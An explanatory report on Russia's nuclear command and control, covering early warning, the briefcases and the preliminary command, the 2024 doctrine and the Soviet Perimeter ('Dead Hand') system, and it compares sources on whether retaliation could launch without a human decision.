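# Russia, human control over nuclear use, and automated retaliation

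## How Russia orders the use of nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to order, launch or hold back its nuclear weapons. In Russia the chain runs from satellites and radars that watch for incoming missiles, through the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff (the country's most senior officer), to the crews of the missile forces, submarines and bombers. The Soviet Union added a backup, Perimeter, which sends the launch order by radio from missiles flown over the country if the ordinary channels no longer work. Most of the debate about whether Russia keeps people in charge concerns Perimeter. But Perimeter is hard to understand without knowing how the ordinary chain works, and that chain also has a good deal of automation.

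A system for ordering nuclear use must ensure that the weapons fire whenever the rightful authority orders it, even during a surprise attack, and never otherwise. These demands conflict because a lock that stops a rogue colonel can also block a legitimate order from a half-destroyed headquarters. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais 2019), a comparison of the nine nuclear-armed states, calls this the "always/never" dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Pavel Podvig (2022), a senior researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, estimates that Russia keeps more than 1,000 warheads at very high readiness, with land-based missiles able to launch within minutes of an order.

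"Human control" of these weapons can mean three separate things:

- Who authorises use? This depends on the law and on who holds the codes.
- Who or what passes the order on? An officer may relay it, or a circuit may, and the same presidential decision can travel either way.
- What controls the weapon after launch? For a ballistic missile, very little: there is no known way to call one back.

Who has legal authority to order a nuclear launch, how the order is relayed, and who carries it out are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. A president may hold sole legal authority over a system that relays his order without further human action, and a crew may turn the final keys without authority to decide anything.

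Russia publishes its rule on who decides to use nuclear weapons, but not how the order is transmitted. For that, outsiders rely on retired Soviet officers and weapons officials, and on the researchers who talked to them. Much of this testimony describes the 1980s.

### Detecting and assessing an attack

Infrared sensors on satellites detect a missile soon after launch. Radars around the edge of the country detect it later, once it has climbed above their horizon.

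The number of working satellites is uncertain. Russia launched the first of the current type, Tundra, in November 2015, and a full set would have ten. On his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), Podvig concluded from orbital data in December 2025 that only one might still be working, down from three in March. He partly withdrew this after colleagues questioned it. In January he explained on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) that his method looked for the careful station-keeping that the older satellites needed, but Tundra satellites have more freedom in their orbits. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* page lists four as possibly operational in January 2026. The radars seem to be in better condition, and the same page lists working ones at eleven sites, ten in Russia and one in Belarus. Podvig still has doubts about individual stations. In an August post on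 Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), he could not tell whether the old radar at Olenegorsk, in the far north-west, still runs.

Processing centres in the west and far east of the country receive the satellite data and pass the results to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk. Part of the assessment that follows is automated. The fullest account is *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019), where NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications. Leonid Ryabikhin served in the Soviet air force and later worked on arms control in Moscow. By his account, a warning message carries a threat level, and the software moves from one level to the next by itself. An operator reports over a separate channel that an automatic warning has gone out, and can argue that it is an error or insignificant and should go no further.

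The engineers first planned to give operators of the older satellites a visual channel, so that a person could look at the picture and judge it, but later removed it. They reasoned that highly qualified people write the algorithm and keep testing it, while an operator has less training and may be in a bad emotional state. The history of false alarms gives some reason to doubt this reasoning. Ryabikhin accepts that an operator rarely has to decide anything, but holds that the process as a whole cannot run without people.

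Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, thinks automation should worry people most in the assessment of warning data and the decision to make the forces able to launch. He reasons that a person who reacts to an alert by reflex adds little, even if the rules require that person's consent.

### The briefcases, the preliminary command and the launch order

Russia's "nuclear briefcase", the Cheget, is a communication terminal in a command network called Kazbek. Kazbek became fully operational in 1985 and supports Kavkaz, a system that lets senior officials talk to one another during a surprise attack. The president and the defence minister each have a briefcase, and the chief of the General Staff probably does too. In 2019 Russia's Zvezda television channel showed what it presented as one of them. According to BusinessLIVE (2022), its panel had a white "launch" button and a red "cancel" button.

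The white button sends the leaders' permission for a launch but does not fire any weapons. Sources differ on how many leaders must take part. Ryabikhin writes that permission requires the code from at least two terminals. Lewis and Tertrais found older accounts in which the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the permission together, but they leave open the exact roles of the minister and the chief. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* also says it is unclear whether all three must act, but describes a system meant to prevent any one person from ordering a launch. Lewis and Tertrais consider the briefcases neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch, because the General Staff holds the launch codes and sends the actual order over other channels.

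Before the leadership can send a launch order, it has to issue what Russian specialists call the preliminary command. In peacetime, the system's configuration makes the transmission of a real launch command "very much impossible", Podvig explained on Michigan Public (2022). The preliminary command raises the readiness of the forces and presumably removes some safety locks so that a launch order can pass through, but it does not launch any weapons. It also gives the military permission to retaliate later if certain conditions hold, including confirmed nuclear explosions on Russian territory and, probably, loss of contact with the leadership.

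As Podvig understands the Soviet arrangement, no one, including the general secretary, could skip this step and launch at once. The general secretary did not have sole authority to launch anyway.

Outsiders may have had one glimpse of the mechanism in recent years. In February 2022, three days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, President Vladimir Putin ordered the deterrent forces into a "special mode of combat duty", a phrase outsiders did not recognise. Podvig thought it mostly meant more staff on shift, but allowed that the order might have opened the communication lines for launch orders, or issued preliminary authorisations that would take effect only in an actual attack.

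The launch order comes last, and for land-based missiles it passes through the Central Command Post of the Strategic Rocket Forces, thirty metres underground at Vlasikha near Moscow. The command post is in constant contact with almost 6,000 duty officers at posts around the country. At the receiving end, two officers must act at the same moment. A newer generation of the command system, which Ryabikhin expected to enter service after 2016, can send orders directly to the launchers and can assign targets to recent missile types while they are in flight. If it works as he describes, fewer people handle the order between Moscow and the missile than in the Soviet design, though he does not say what the crews would still do.

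Warheads for bombers and shorter-range weapons are normally kept in storage, often several kilometres or more from the aircraft or launcher. After an order to use them, guards and vehicles would first have to move the warheads, and Podvig expects the United States would notice.

### What the 2024 doctrine permits

The current public rules are in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), the English text of a document that Putin approved on 19 November 2024. Under paragraph 20, the decision to use nuclear weapons "is made by the President". That sentence gives no one else a role, yet the command system seems to need at least two people. Both can be true because, as Lewis and Tertrais explain, legal authority to order a launch is different from the practical ability to carry it out, and most nuclear states deliberately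 give them to different people.

Under paragraph 18, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against itself or its allies. It may also use them in response to a conventional attack on Russia or Belarus that creates "a critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* notes that the 2020 version set a higher threshold for conventional attacks, requiring a threat to "the very existence of the state". According to the Belfer Center's comparison of the two texts, Russia also now treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both.

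Paragraph 19 lists conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use. One is reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies. Another is similar data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. A third is enemy action against infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the nuclear response, which as worded includes an attack on the command system. None of these conditions requires the president to use nuclear weapons, but the first allows him to do so on sensor data alone, before anything has exploded.

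The text lists centralised command over nuclear use among its principles, but it makes no provision for a president who is dead or out of contact. It also doesn't mention Perimeter or specify how much of the chain may be automated. Under the constitution, the prime minister succeeds as acting president, apparently with the president's nuclear powers.

### Riding out an attack or launching on warning

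An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly from the United States to Russia, but one launched from a submarine near the Russian coast may need only ten to fifteen minutes. How a government plans to use that time shapes the rest of its command system.

Launch on warning means launching when sensors report incoming missiles, before any has exploded. Russia would have to detect and assess the attack, decide, send the order and get its missiles out of their silos while the incoming missiles are still in flight. By common rough estimates, the president might have about ten minutes to decide if the attack came from land-based missiles. If submarines attacked Moscow, he might have practically no time. Retaliation after ride-out means launching only after enemy warheads have exploded on one's own territory. The decision can then wait until after the missiles arrive, but enough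 launchers, communications and people must survive to retaliate.

In a 2019 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig argued that Soviet forces planned mainly to ride out an attack before retaliating. His main source is Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s and died in 2007. Khromov's handwritten notes on Podvig's book about the Soviet arsenal corrected its terminology. Soviet planners distinguished three kinds of strike. *Otvetnyy udar*, the primary option, is retaliation after ride-out. *Vstrechnyy udar* is a launch before any impact, which corresponds to launch on warning, and according to Khromov the Soviet Union never relied on it. *Otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, or launch under attack, is a launch after some warheads have landed and while the rest are on their way. Western authors had often taken this last term to mean launch on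 warning, which made the Soviet Union look readier to launch early than it was.

Even launch under attack was a late addition, made possible by an expensive programme in the early 1980s to build missiles that could fly through nuclear explosions. According to Khromov's second note, the minutes between detection and the first impact are used to decide and to prepare the strike, and the order can go out only after the first explosions on the country's soil.

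Podvig argues that the purpose of warning satellites and radars is to support the preliminary command. When an alarm comes, leaders can issue this command and wait, because it commits them to nothing irreversible. They do not have to choose between launching and losing their forces. American planners could check an alarm in time to act on it by observing the same missiles with two types of sensor, but Soviet planners mostly could not. In an earlier post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2015), Podvig wrote that their second check was a system that detected detonations on Soviet soil. He concludes that the Soviet Union could have absorbed a small accidental launch without a massive reply, and that no false alarm by itself would have started a war.

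There is reason for some caution because the evidence is the recollection of one well-placed man, Khromov. However, Podvig found nothing in the archive papers he knows that contradicts Khromov, and the design of the command system fits his account. Podvig has also changed his mind. *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System* (Podvig, 1994) treated launch on warning as an important part of both countries' deterrence policies. He later attributed the confusion over terms in his book to the influence of the American debate.

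Podvig is much less sure about present-day Russia, saying "we don't really know." Putin has described in an interview a scenario that looks like launch on warning, and the first condition in paragraph 19 would permit it. But Podvig argues that Moscow's distance from the oceans still leaves its leaders too little time to decide, even with better radars, and he sees no reason why the principles of the old system should have changed. That seems the more persuasive reading of what the system is built for. It does not rule out a president choosing to launch on warning, which the 2024 text allows.

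### Automated, automatic and delegated

Russian writers distinguish between automated and automatic systems, a distinction English often blurs. In an automated system (*avtomatizirovannyy*), machines collect and pass on information, but a person takes the final step. Kazbek is automated because it carries the codes but people have to send them. An automatic system (*avtomaticheskiy*), once someone has switched it on, completes the sequence by itself when set conditions are met. The warning software that raises the threat level without human approval is a small-scale example. In practice, the difference can be small. Podvig imagines an officer inside a mountain who has been told to turn a key when a red light comes on, and asks how much it matters whether he turns it or a wire connects the light to the lock.

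One argument for keeping an officer in the launch process is that, unlike an automatic system, he might refuse. But this only helps if he has enough time and information to doubt the warning signal, and some authority to act on that doubt.

How much standing he has depends partly on predelegation, which is authority a leader gives subordinate officers in advance to launch under stated conditions. Lewis and Tertrais record that American commanders held such authority from 1957 to 1968, for cases when time was too short for a presidential decision or nobody could reach the president, and that Britain's Royal Air Force Strike Command held it during the Cold War. In the Soviet design, the preliminary command gave similar permission, but at the moment of danger rather than years ahead. Podvig counts predelegation among the system's ordinary features, whereas Lewis and Tertrais believe there was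 none outside Perimeter. They seem to be describing the same arrangement under different names, since the conditions Lewis and Tertrais give for Perimeter, explosions on Russian soil and lost contact with the leaders, closely match those Podvig gives for the reserve command posts in general.

Defenders of such arrangements usually argue that they support strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first in a crisis or to race for an advantage. If retaliation will follow even after the leaders are dead, an enemy gains little by killing them, and the leaders have less reason to launch early for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. Podvig applied this reasoning to the 2022 alert. He argued that the "special mode" may even have made the situation more stable by assuring the Kremlin that its forces could answer an attack in any circumstances, though he called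 "more stable" a relative term and did not rule out a first use of nuclear weapons.

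## How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

The preliminary command gives officers conditional permission, but this is useless unless they can still send orders to the missiles after nuclear explosions have cut the cables and wrecked the radio stations. The Soviet solution, Perimeter, consisted of command missiles, which carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast the launch order to any surviving weapons.

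Western writers usually use "Perimeter", and the nickname Dead Hand, for the whole arrangement that lets retaliation follow the loss of the leadership, including the sensors, the bunker and the officers on duty in it. Podvig considers this usage not quite correct. He describes Perimeter as one of many channels for the launch order, and adds that the Soviet Union had a number of reserve command posts, some of them on aircraft, that could act if contact with Moscow was lost. This difference in usage explains some apparent disagreements. For example, a journalist may write that Perimeter would give launch authority to a junior officer. In Podvig's terms, Soviet rules gave that authority to the officer's command post, and Perimeter only carried the order.

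### Why the Soviet Union built it

The Soviet Union feared a decapitating strike, an attack meant to kill a country's leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation. The best-known account of how this fear led to Perimeter is the Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009). Its main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had helped build the system.

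Thompson sets the story in the early 1980s, when Ronald Reagan's administration was expanding the American arsenal and one of its senior officials spoke of nuclear war as survivable. In 1983 Reagan announced a plan for missile defence. Soviet planners knew that a shield could not stop thousands of missiles at once, but it might stop the few Soviet missiles left after an American first strike. In December 1983, the United States installed accurate Pershing II missiles in Germany. According to Thompson, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between the first radar detection and impact. *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Ezra Beudot that relies heavily on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), puts the flight time to Moscow at six minutes.

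These fears were real, but they came too late to explain why the project started. Beudot, citing Hoffman, reports that work on Perimeter began in 1974, seven years before Reagan took office.

A change in Soviet planning explains that date better. In his 2019 post on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig writes that it is hard to identify any definite Soviet strategy before the late 1960s, and that some scenarios may have included striking first. A dispute that specialists call the "small civil war" followed. Once planners reviewed their options systematically, they dropped the first strike, which the Soviet Union could not realistically carry out, and made retaliation after riding out an attack the core of their strategy.

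The Soviet Union built hardened silos in the early 1970s to protect its launchers, and Perimeter gave similar protection to the launch order. Worry about losing the command system continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the book on the arsenal that Khromov annotated, Russian military doctrine allowed a first strike if an enemy attacked key parts of the warning or command system.

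Beudot's essay, by contrast, describes Soviet policy before Perimeter as launch on warning and claims that Perimeter allowed the country to move away from it. Khromov's notes contradict this. If he is right, Perimeter made an existing plan workable. He was much closer to the decisions than Beudot, and the 1974 start fits his version.

The main command network, Signal, dated from 1958. Engineers modernised it in the mid-1970s as Signal-M, which stored several attack plans and had what Hoffman calls a remote-control launch button. The planners also had doubts about the launch crews. In exercises, many officers who received a launch order phoned headquarters to ask whether it was genuine. Missiles that fired on a radio signal would not need those officers or the telephone line.

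Perimeter was also meant to take pressure off ageing leaders. Hoffman explained in ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) that they could turn the system on and leave the decision on whether to retaliate to somebody else. Leonid Brezhnev, who was in power when work on Perimeter began, dreaded having to order a retaliatory strike. Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country when the system was nearly ready, spent most of his time in office in a hospital bed.

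### Building and testing it

The hardest engineering requirement was that the command missile and its transmitter work during a nuclear war. Military Review's *System "Perimeter"* describes ground tests at the Kharkov Institute of Physics and Technology, at the nuclear test site on Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, and in the laboratories of VNIIEF, a nuclear weapons institute in Arzamas. The equipment kept working under nuclear effects stronger than the Ministry of Defence had specified.

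The command missile was originally meant to carry orders to the Strategic Missile Forces. During its flight tests, which ended in March 1982, the government added more recipients. According to Missilery.info, these were missile submarines, long-range and naval bombers (both on their airfields and in the air), and the command posts of the air force and navy.

The most important trial for the idea of crewless retaliation took place in November 1984. The Soviet military launched a command missile, and once its engines had stopped and its head was coasting, it sent a launch command to an R-36M, a heavy silo-based missile. Earlier tests had shown that the transmitter could fly and survive, but this one used it to launch another missile.

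Sources disagree about when Perimeter entered service. Some give 1983, but January 1985 has better support. Military Review and Missilery.info give that month, and Thompson and Beudot give the year 1985. A 1983 start would also have put Perimeter on duty at least ten months before the November 1984 trial, which is possible but would be odd.

The agreement on 1985 is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. Military Review and Missilery.info describe the hardness tests in nearly the same words, so they probably share a Russian original. Thompson and Hoffman both drew on Yarynich, and Beudot relied mainly on Hoffman. Still, nothing in these accounts favours the earlier date.

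According to Missilery.info, the complex performed its task for more than ten years. Yarynich told Thompson in 2009 that engineers were continually upgrading the system. The rest of this section describes the Soviet design of the 1980s, and later versions may differ in detail.

### One attack, step by step

The following sequence combines the accounts of Podvig, Thompson and Hoffman. It assumes that American missiles are on their way to Moscow in the late 1980s.

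1. People give permission. The warning system reports an attack, and the leadership issues the preliminary command. The command system can now carry a launch order, and the reserve command posts wait for one. If the leaders survive and decide to retaliate, they send the order through the ordinary channels and none of the later conditions matters.

2. Machines look for nuclear explosions. Instruments on the ground watch for the physical effects of a detonation on Soviet territory. A report that missiles are in the air is not enough.

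3. Machines check whether the leadership can still communicate. In Thompson's version, the system tests the links to the war room of the General Staff. If a link still works and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system takes this to mean that someone is alive who could order a counterattack, and it shuts down. If the line is dead, the next step follows immediately.

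4. Authority passes to the officers on duty. No person makes this transfer at the time. It happens because the conditions hold, under a rule that people wrote earlier and the leaders activated with the preliminary command. The officers sit in a deep, hardened bunker, and the transfer skips every layer of command between them and the head of state.

5. The officers decide whether to launch. This is the last human act in the sequence. They use some kind of button, key or switch to send the command missiles up.

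6. The command missiles fly. They leave silos built to withstand blast and electromagnetic pulse, climb over the country and radio coded orders to the weapons below. Nobody steers this stage.

7. Surviving silo missiles fire without their crews. The radio signal reaches the silo directly, and the missile launches whether or not anyone in the regiment is alive to go through the procedure.

Later versions of the system could also send the order to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. Podvig describes launches without crews only for missiles in silos, so the crews of the other weapons presumably still had to carry out the order. But silo missiles were a very large part of the force. Beudot, citing an American reference work on Soviet weapons, counts 1,398 intercontinental missile launchers in 1985, with more than 6,400 warheads.

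People act only in steps 1 and 5, each time with partial information. In step 1, the leaders give permission after a warning but before anything has exploded. In step 5, the officers in the bunker act after instruments have registered explosions, but they have nobody to ask what happened or whether the war is already over.

If nobody could skip the preliminary command, a strike that killed the leaders before they issued it would have left the officers in the bunker with no authority and a system that would not transmit their order. Perimeter protected the Soviet Union against losing its leaders after they had reacted to a warning, but did much less against an attack that the warning system missed. This made the warning satellites and radars more important than the usual descriptions suggest.

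Speed may have mattered in the later steps. A reader commenting on Podvig's 2019 post suggested that the system made most sense in the short interval between the first warheads landing on Moscow and others reaching the missile fields further south. An order sent in that interval could launch missiles before the attack destroyed them. This would be launch under attack, and it would help explain the programme to harden missiles against explosions. According to Khromov, that programme, especially its electronics, cost as much as the hardened silos had.

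### Where the accounts differ

All three accounts agree on the outline: permission in advance, evidence of explosions, silence from the leadership. They differ in several details.

| | Thompson | Hoffman, as Beudot reports him | Podvig |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What starts it | A high official switches it on in a crisis | Permission to fire, given in advance | The preliminary command, normally after detection of an attack |
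| Evidence of explosions | Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors | Seismic, light, radioactivity and over-pressure sensors | Confirmed detonations, with no list of instruments |
| Silence from the leadership | Dead lines to the General Staff's war room | Lost contact with political and military leaders | Lost communication with the leadership |
| Who is in the bunker | Whoever is on duty, perhaps a minister, perhaps a junior officer | Three duty officers | The staff of any of several reserve command posts |

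Thompson describes "four if/then propositions" and Hoffman three conditions, but the lists are nearly the same. Thompson's fourth proposition appears to be the decision of the person in the bunker, which Hoffman treats as the step after his three conditions are met. Only Thompson mentions the waiting period of 15 minutes to an hour, which is important because it describes how the system would stand down after an accident or a small strike.

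The sensor lists differ only in the light sensor, which seems minor. Thompson leaves open the bigger question of how many kinds of sensor had to agree. An earthquake might satisfy the condition if one kind was enough, but a false reading would be very unlikely if the system also required radiation and a pressure wave. Thompson asked Yarynich about a scenario in which a computer virus, an earthquake, a reactor meltdown and a power cut together caused the system to register that war had begun. Yarynich did not defend the sensors, but answered that a person would still be there to stop the system.

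The more important question is when the leaders switch the system on. If they give the preliminary command only after the warning system has detected an attack, as Podvig believes was normal, the officers in the bunker hold their conditional authority for minutes, or until the leaders cancel the alarm. In Thompson's version, the leaders can turn the system on in a crisis, or when radar shows something ominous but unclear, and then wait. The officers could then hold their authority for much longer, leaving more time for a sensor fault and a simultaneous communications failure to do harm. Beudot describes a system on permanent alert since 1985, but the essay also lists advance permission among the conditions, so a crew could be on watch all year without being able to launch anything.

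Accounts differ on whether the officers were really free to refuse to launch. Yarynich told Thompson that if there are explosions and all communications are broken, the people in the facility "can" launch, and he stressed the word. In Hoffman's book, Yarynich calls them a "last layer of sanity" and asks what would be the point of launching with half the globe already gone. Hoffman was less confident, and thought a well-drilled crew "would naturally push the button" once its short checklist was complete. He told ABC News that the officers were "the so-called human firewall" and had criteria to apply, but that people who had studied the system disagreed about whether the officers would hesitate.

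Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do himself, alone in the bunker. Yarynich shook his head and could not say.

Neither Thompson nor Podvig quotes the officers' written orders, which would show whether the rules required them to launch or merely allowed it. Yarynich's "can" is the best evidence that the officers had a choice. But even with permission to refuse, an officer would be less likely to do so if he had just lost contact with his country's government, had evidence that nuclear weapons had hit the country, and had trained to follow a checklist.

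Soviet planners also seem to have treated officers' doubts as a problem in the silos but as the safeguard in the bunker. When silo crews phoned headquarters to question an order, they gave planners a reason to remove the crews from the process. Planners may have trusted the bunker crew to use its judgment because a few selected officers are easier to train and trust than the crews of more than a thousand silos. Or the bunker crew may have been there mainly because the high command would not accept a system with nobody in it. Yarynich told Thompson that the high command had rejected several earlier designs that had no human involvement.

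Sources use the name "Dead Hand" for different systems. In the ABC News report, it refers to one of those rejected designs, in which a computer would do everything, and "Perimeter" refers to the system the Soviet Union built. Thompson uses "Dead Hand" as a nickname for Perimeter itself. The statements that the Russians rejected Dead Hand and that Dead Hand is still in place are therefore both correct in their authors' usage.

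### Who described it, and how they knew

Much of what outsiders know about the bunker and its officers comes from Yarynich, who spent 30 years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff and worked on Perimeter himself. He wrote about it from 1993 and also published a book on nuclear command, *C3* (2003). He was not a neutral witness, because he was proud of the system and thought Russia should publicise it to deter future enemies. His knowledge was also incomplete by 2009, when he was not sure whether the officers would still press a button or would now turn a key.

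Bruce Blair, a former American Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher on nuclear command, brought Perimeter to a wide American readership in October 1993 with a New York Times article headlined "Russia's Doomsday Machine". Yarynich wrote in the same newspaper under the headline "The Doomsday Machine's Safety Catch". Later writers have tended to emphasize either the machine, as in Blair's headline, or the person who could stop it, as in Yarynich's. Blair knew American launch procedures from experience but depended on others for information about the Soviet side. Thompson notes that by 2009 neither Blair nor anyone else in the United States had up-to-date information on the system.

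Hoffman's book draws on interviews with political leaders, scientists and officers, and on unpublished documents, which is a broader base than Thompson's. But on what the officers would do, Hoffman, like Thompson, quotes Yarynich. So the two 2009 accounts are not independent on that question, where independent evidence would help most.

Thompson looked for other witnesses. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, and Vitali Tsygichko, a defence adviser, confirmed that the system existed. Vladimir Dvorkin, a former official of the Strategic Rocket Forces, showed Thompson out almost as soon as he raised the subject. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator when the system was created, said that nobody had told him about it. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, had never heard of it either. Because the system was so secret, very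 few people could correct Yarynich if his memory was wrong.

Many later descriptions add nothing to this evidence. ABC News retold Thompson's sequence, though it also interviewed Hoffman and Blair, and IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reproduced his if/then passage at length. The wide repetition of the four conditions therefore doesn't show that many people have confirmed them.

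Podvig's evidence is the closest to independent, though he also uses Yarynich's book. He worked from Soviet documents and long conversations with Khromov, who saw the strategic programmes from outside the rocket forces. Khromov's notes support the condition on which the whole sequence depends, that explosions come before any retaliation. Russian technical histories separately support the accounts of the command missiles. There is much less evidence for the size and makeup of the bunker crew, or for how much choice it had.

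The location of the crew that went on duty in 1985 is one of the less certain details. Beudot places the crew deep beneath the Ural Mountains, but a chronology that Podvig published in translation dates the start of construction on the mountain command post there, Kosvinsky Kamen, to 1982. That left little time to dig and equip it, so the crew was more likely somewhere else.

By 2009 the specialists disagreed about whether the system was fully in use. Hoffman saw some signs that Russia had begun to shut down parts of it. Blair thought its status was essentially unchanged, and that Russia had no reason to switch it off while both countries kept thousands of weapons ready to launch.

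### What the United States had

The United States also had command missiles, the basic device in Perimeter. Under the Emergency Rocket Communications System, some Minuteman missiles carried transmitters instead of warheads, to broadcast the order to retaliate if an attack had destroyed other communications.

The United States also passed launch authority to people outside the capital. From 1961 to 1990 it kept a command aircraft, called Looking Glass, in the air around the clock. The aircraft could communicate with the missile silos and give the launch order if an attack had destroyed the command centres on the ground. Thompson writes that the crews had both the ability and the authority to launch a retaliatory strike throughout the Cold War. This is hard to reconcile with Lewis and Tertrais's finding that American commanders held predelegated authority from 1957 to 1968. Perhaps the crews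 could send the order throughout the period, but the rules about when they might do so without the president changed.

American controls on lower-ranking officers were sometimes weaker than they looked. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, ordered numerical locks for nuclear weapons because leaders feared a rogue officer might launch a small strike alone. According to Thompson, Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, resented the locks and set all the codes to zeros, and the Defense Department found out only in 1977. Beudot adds that American submarine captains could launch at their own discretion, and that this was one uncertainty that troubled Soviet leaders.

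The United States also had seismic and radiation sensors that could detect nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. Unlike the Soviet Union, it never connected them to its retaliation plans. Thompson attributes this to fear of an accident.

Perimeter was unusual in how it combined parts that both countries had. American officers on an aircraft would have to establish that the president and the ground command centres were gone before acting, whereas in the Soviet system instruments checked whether the command had been lost, and the result determined whether the officers had any authority to act. Thompson concludes that the American system relied more on people and less on machines, which seems right for the stage between the attack and the decision. The systems differed less in how the launch order reached the missiles, since the American aircraft, like the Soviet command missiles, could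 send it to silos whose own command centres had gone.

Podvig regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal and even essential part of operating nuclear forces, and on that view Looking Glass and Perimeter did the same job. They do seem to have had the same purpose, but an officer on Looking Glass could ask other people what they had seen before deciding whether the government was gone. Officers in the Perimeter bunker would learn this from sensors and a dead communications line, and by then they would already have the authority to launch.

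## Whether Perimeter can launch without a human decision

Every well-sourced account of the Soviet and Russian system includes at least one human decision, because someone at the top must first give permission. The dispute is over whether officers in the bunker must then decide to launch the command missiles, or whether the system also has an automatic mode that can launch them without the officers.

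### The automatic option in the 1980s

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes an automatic mode that Soviet designers planned before Perimeter entered service. The supreme commander could switch the system on at the first signs of a nuclear attack, which would start a waiting period. If no order to stop arrived in that time, the command missiles would launch by themselves. The plan relied on living leaders to cancel the launch if they found the alarm was false, so it treated the lack of an order as a sign that the attack was real and had killed them.

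The planners later rejected this version because they might not be able to stop the sequence once it started. The chapter concludes that "by all indications" the Soviet Union never deployed it, and that a person in the central command post or a reserve one has to order the launch of the command missiles. Its one reservation is that guaranteed launch may have been reserved for a specially hardened command centre, apparently the General Staff's bunker under Yamantau, another mountain in the Urals. According to the chapter's notes, there was almost no public information about the command system. The few sources they list include Blair and Yarynich, so the chapter is not much of an independent check on those two men.

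Automatic retaliation still had a supporter in Oleg Belyakov, who headed the defence industry department of the Communist Party's Central Committee. He complained in a memorandum that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation was not getting enough attention. The exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026) summarises the memorandum in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, and The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) dates what seems to be the same document to 1985. Under the proposal, the leaders would put the system into automatic mode when nuclear war seemed imminent and officially tell the adversary. Podvig presumes that they would have switched it on by issuing the preliminary command at the start of the crisis, without waiting for a missile warning.

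Telling the other side was probably essential to the scheme, because an automatic system cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine but has not yet announced it, with disastrous results. Podvig thinks a command system that needs only confirmation of an attack, once the leaders have given the preliminary command, is not far from Kubrick's machine.

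The memorandum is good evidence about practice in the mid-1980s. If the military had adopted the proposal, an official in Belyakov's position would have known and would have had no reason to complain. It is weaker evidence about whether the equipment could already have run in automatic mode, or whether somebody took up the proposal later. Khodorkovsky reports Podvig's view that no documentary evidence shows the Soviet Perimeter ever working in fully automatic mode, which is a narrower claim than saying it never did.

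Podvig's wording has changed. In a 2006 post about the Central Committee document, which The Insider quotes, he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In September 2026 he wrote that the ability to work in automatic mode "existed back in the 1980s as well". The two statements are compatible if the first is about Perimeter in his strict sense, as a channel that carries the launch order, and the second is about the reserve command posts, where someone or something decides to send it. But he also says the automatic option was possible "in principle", which could mean that Soviet engineers had installed and tested the equipment, or only that they could easily have connected it. His terms do not clarify which he meant, because in the same post he calls the version with no further human input "automated", where Russian usage would require "automatic".

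### What officials have confirmed

General Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed, according to LB.ua's *Медіа* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. He did so in an interview, and Dima (2026) notes in *Rusia modernizează un buncăr nuclear secret din Urali* that he offered no public proof. As head of the force that operates the system, he was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in foreign governments believing him, because Perimeter can deter them only if they think it exists. His confirmation does not settle who or what makes the final decision to launch.

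Russia's plans for new command missiles are better evidence that it means to keep Perimeter in service. The Soviet Union built the first command missile from the MR UR-100 UTTKh, a silo-based intercontinental missile. It then built two mobile versions, Gorn from the Pioneer missile and Sirena from the Topol. In December 2019 Aleksei Krivoruchko, a deputy defence minister, told the newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* about plans for another mobile system, Sirena-M, which uses the current Yars missile and was due to reach the military by 2025. The Bulgarian news report *Денят на Страшния съд* recounts the interview and adds that the new system's location is secret. Outsiders know that the older Sirena launchers were with a regiment near Yurya in the Kirov region because Russia and the United States exchanged such data under their arms treaties.

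At a meeting on the nuclear forces on 11 November 2020, President Putin said that the systems controlling them must work even under nuclear attack, and that Russia was completing a protected command post. He did not name the site, but *«Периметр» в строю*, a report in the tabloid Life.ru, took it to be in the Urals.

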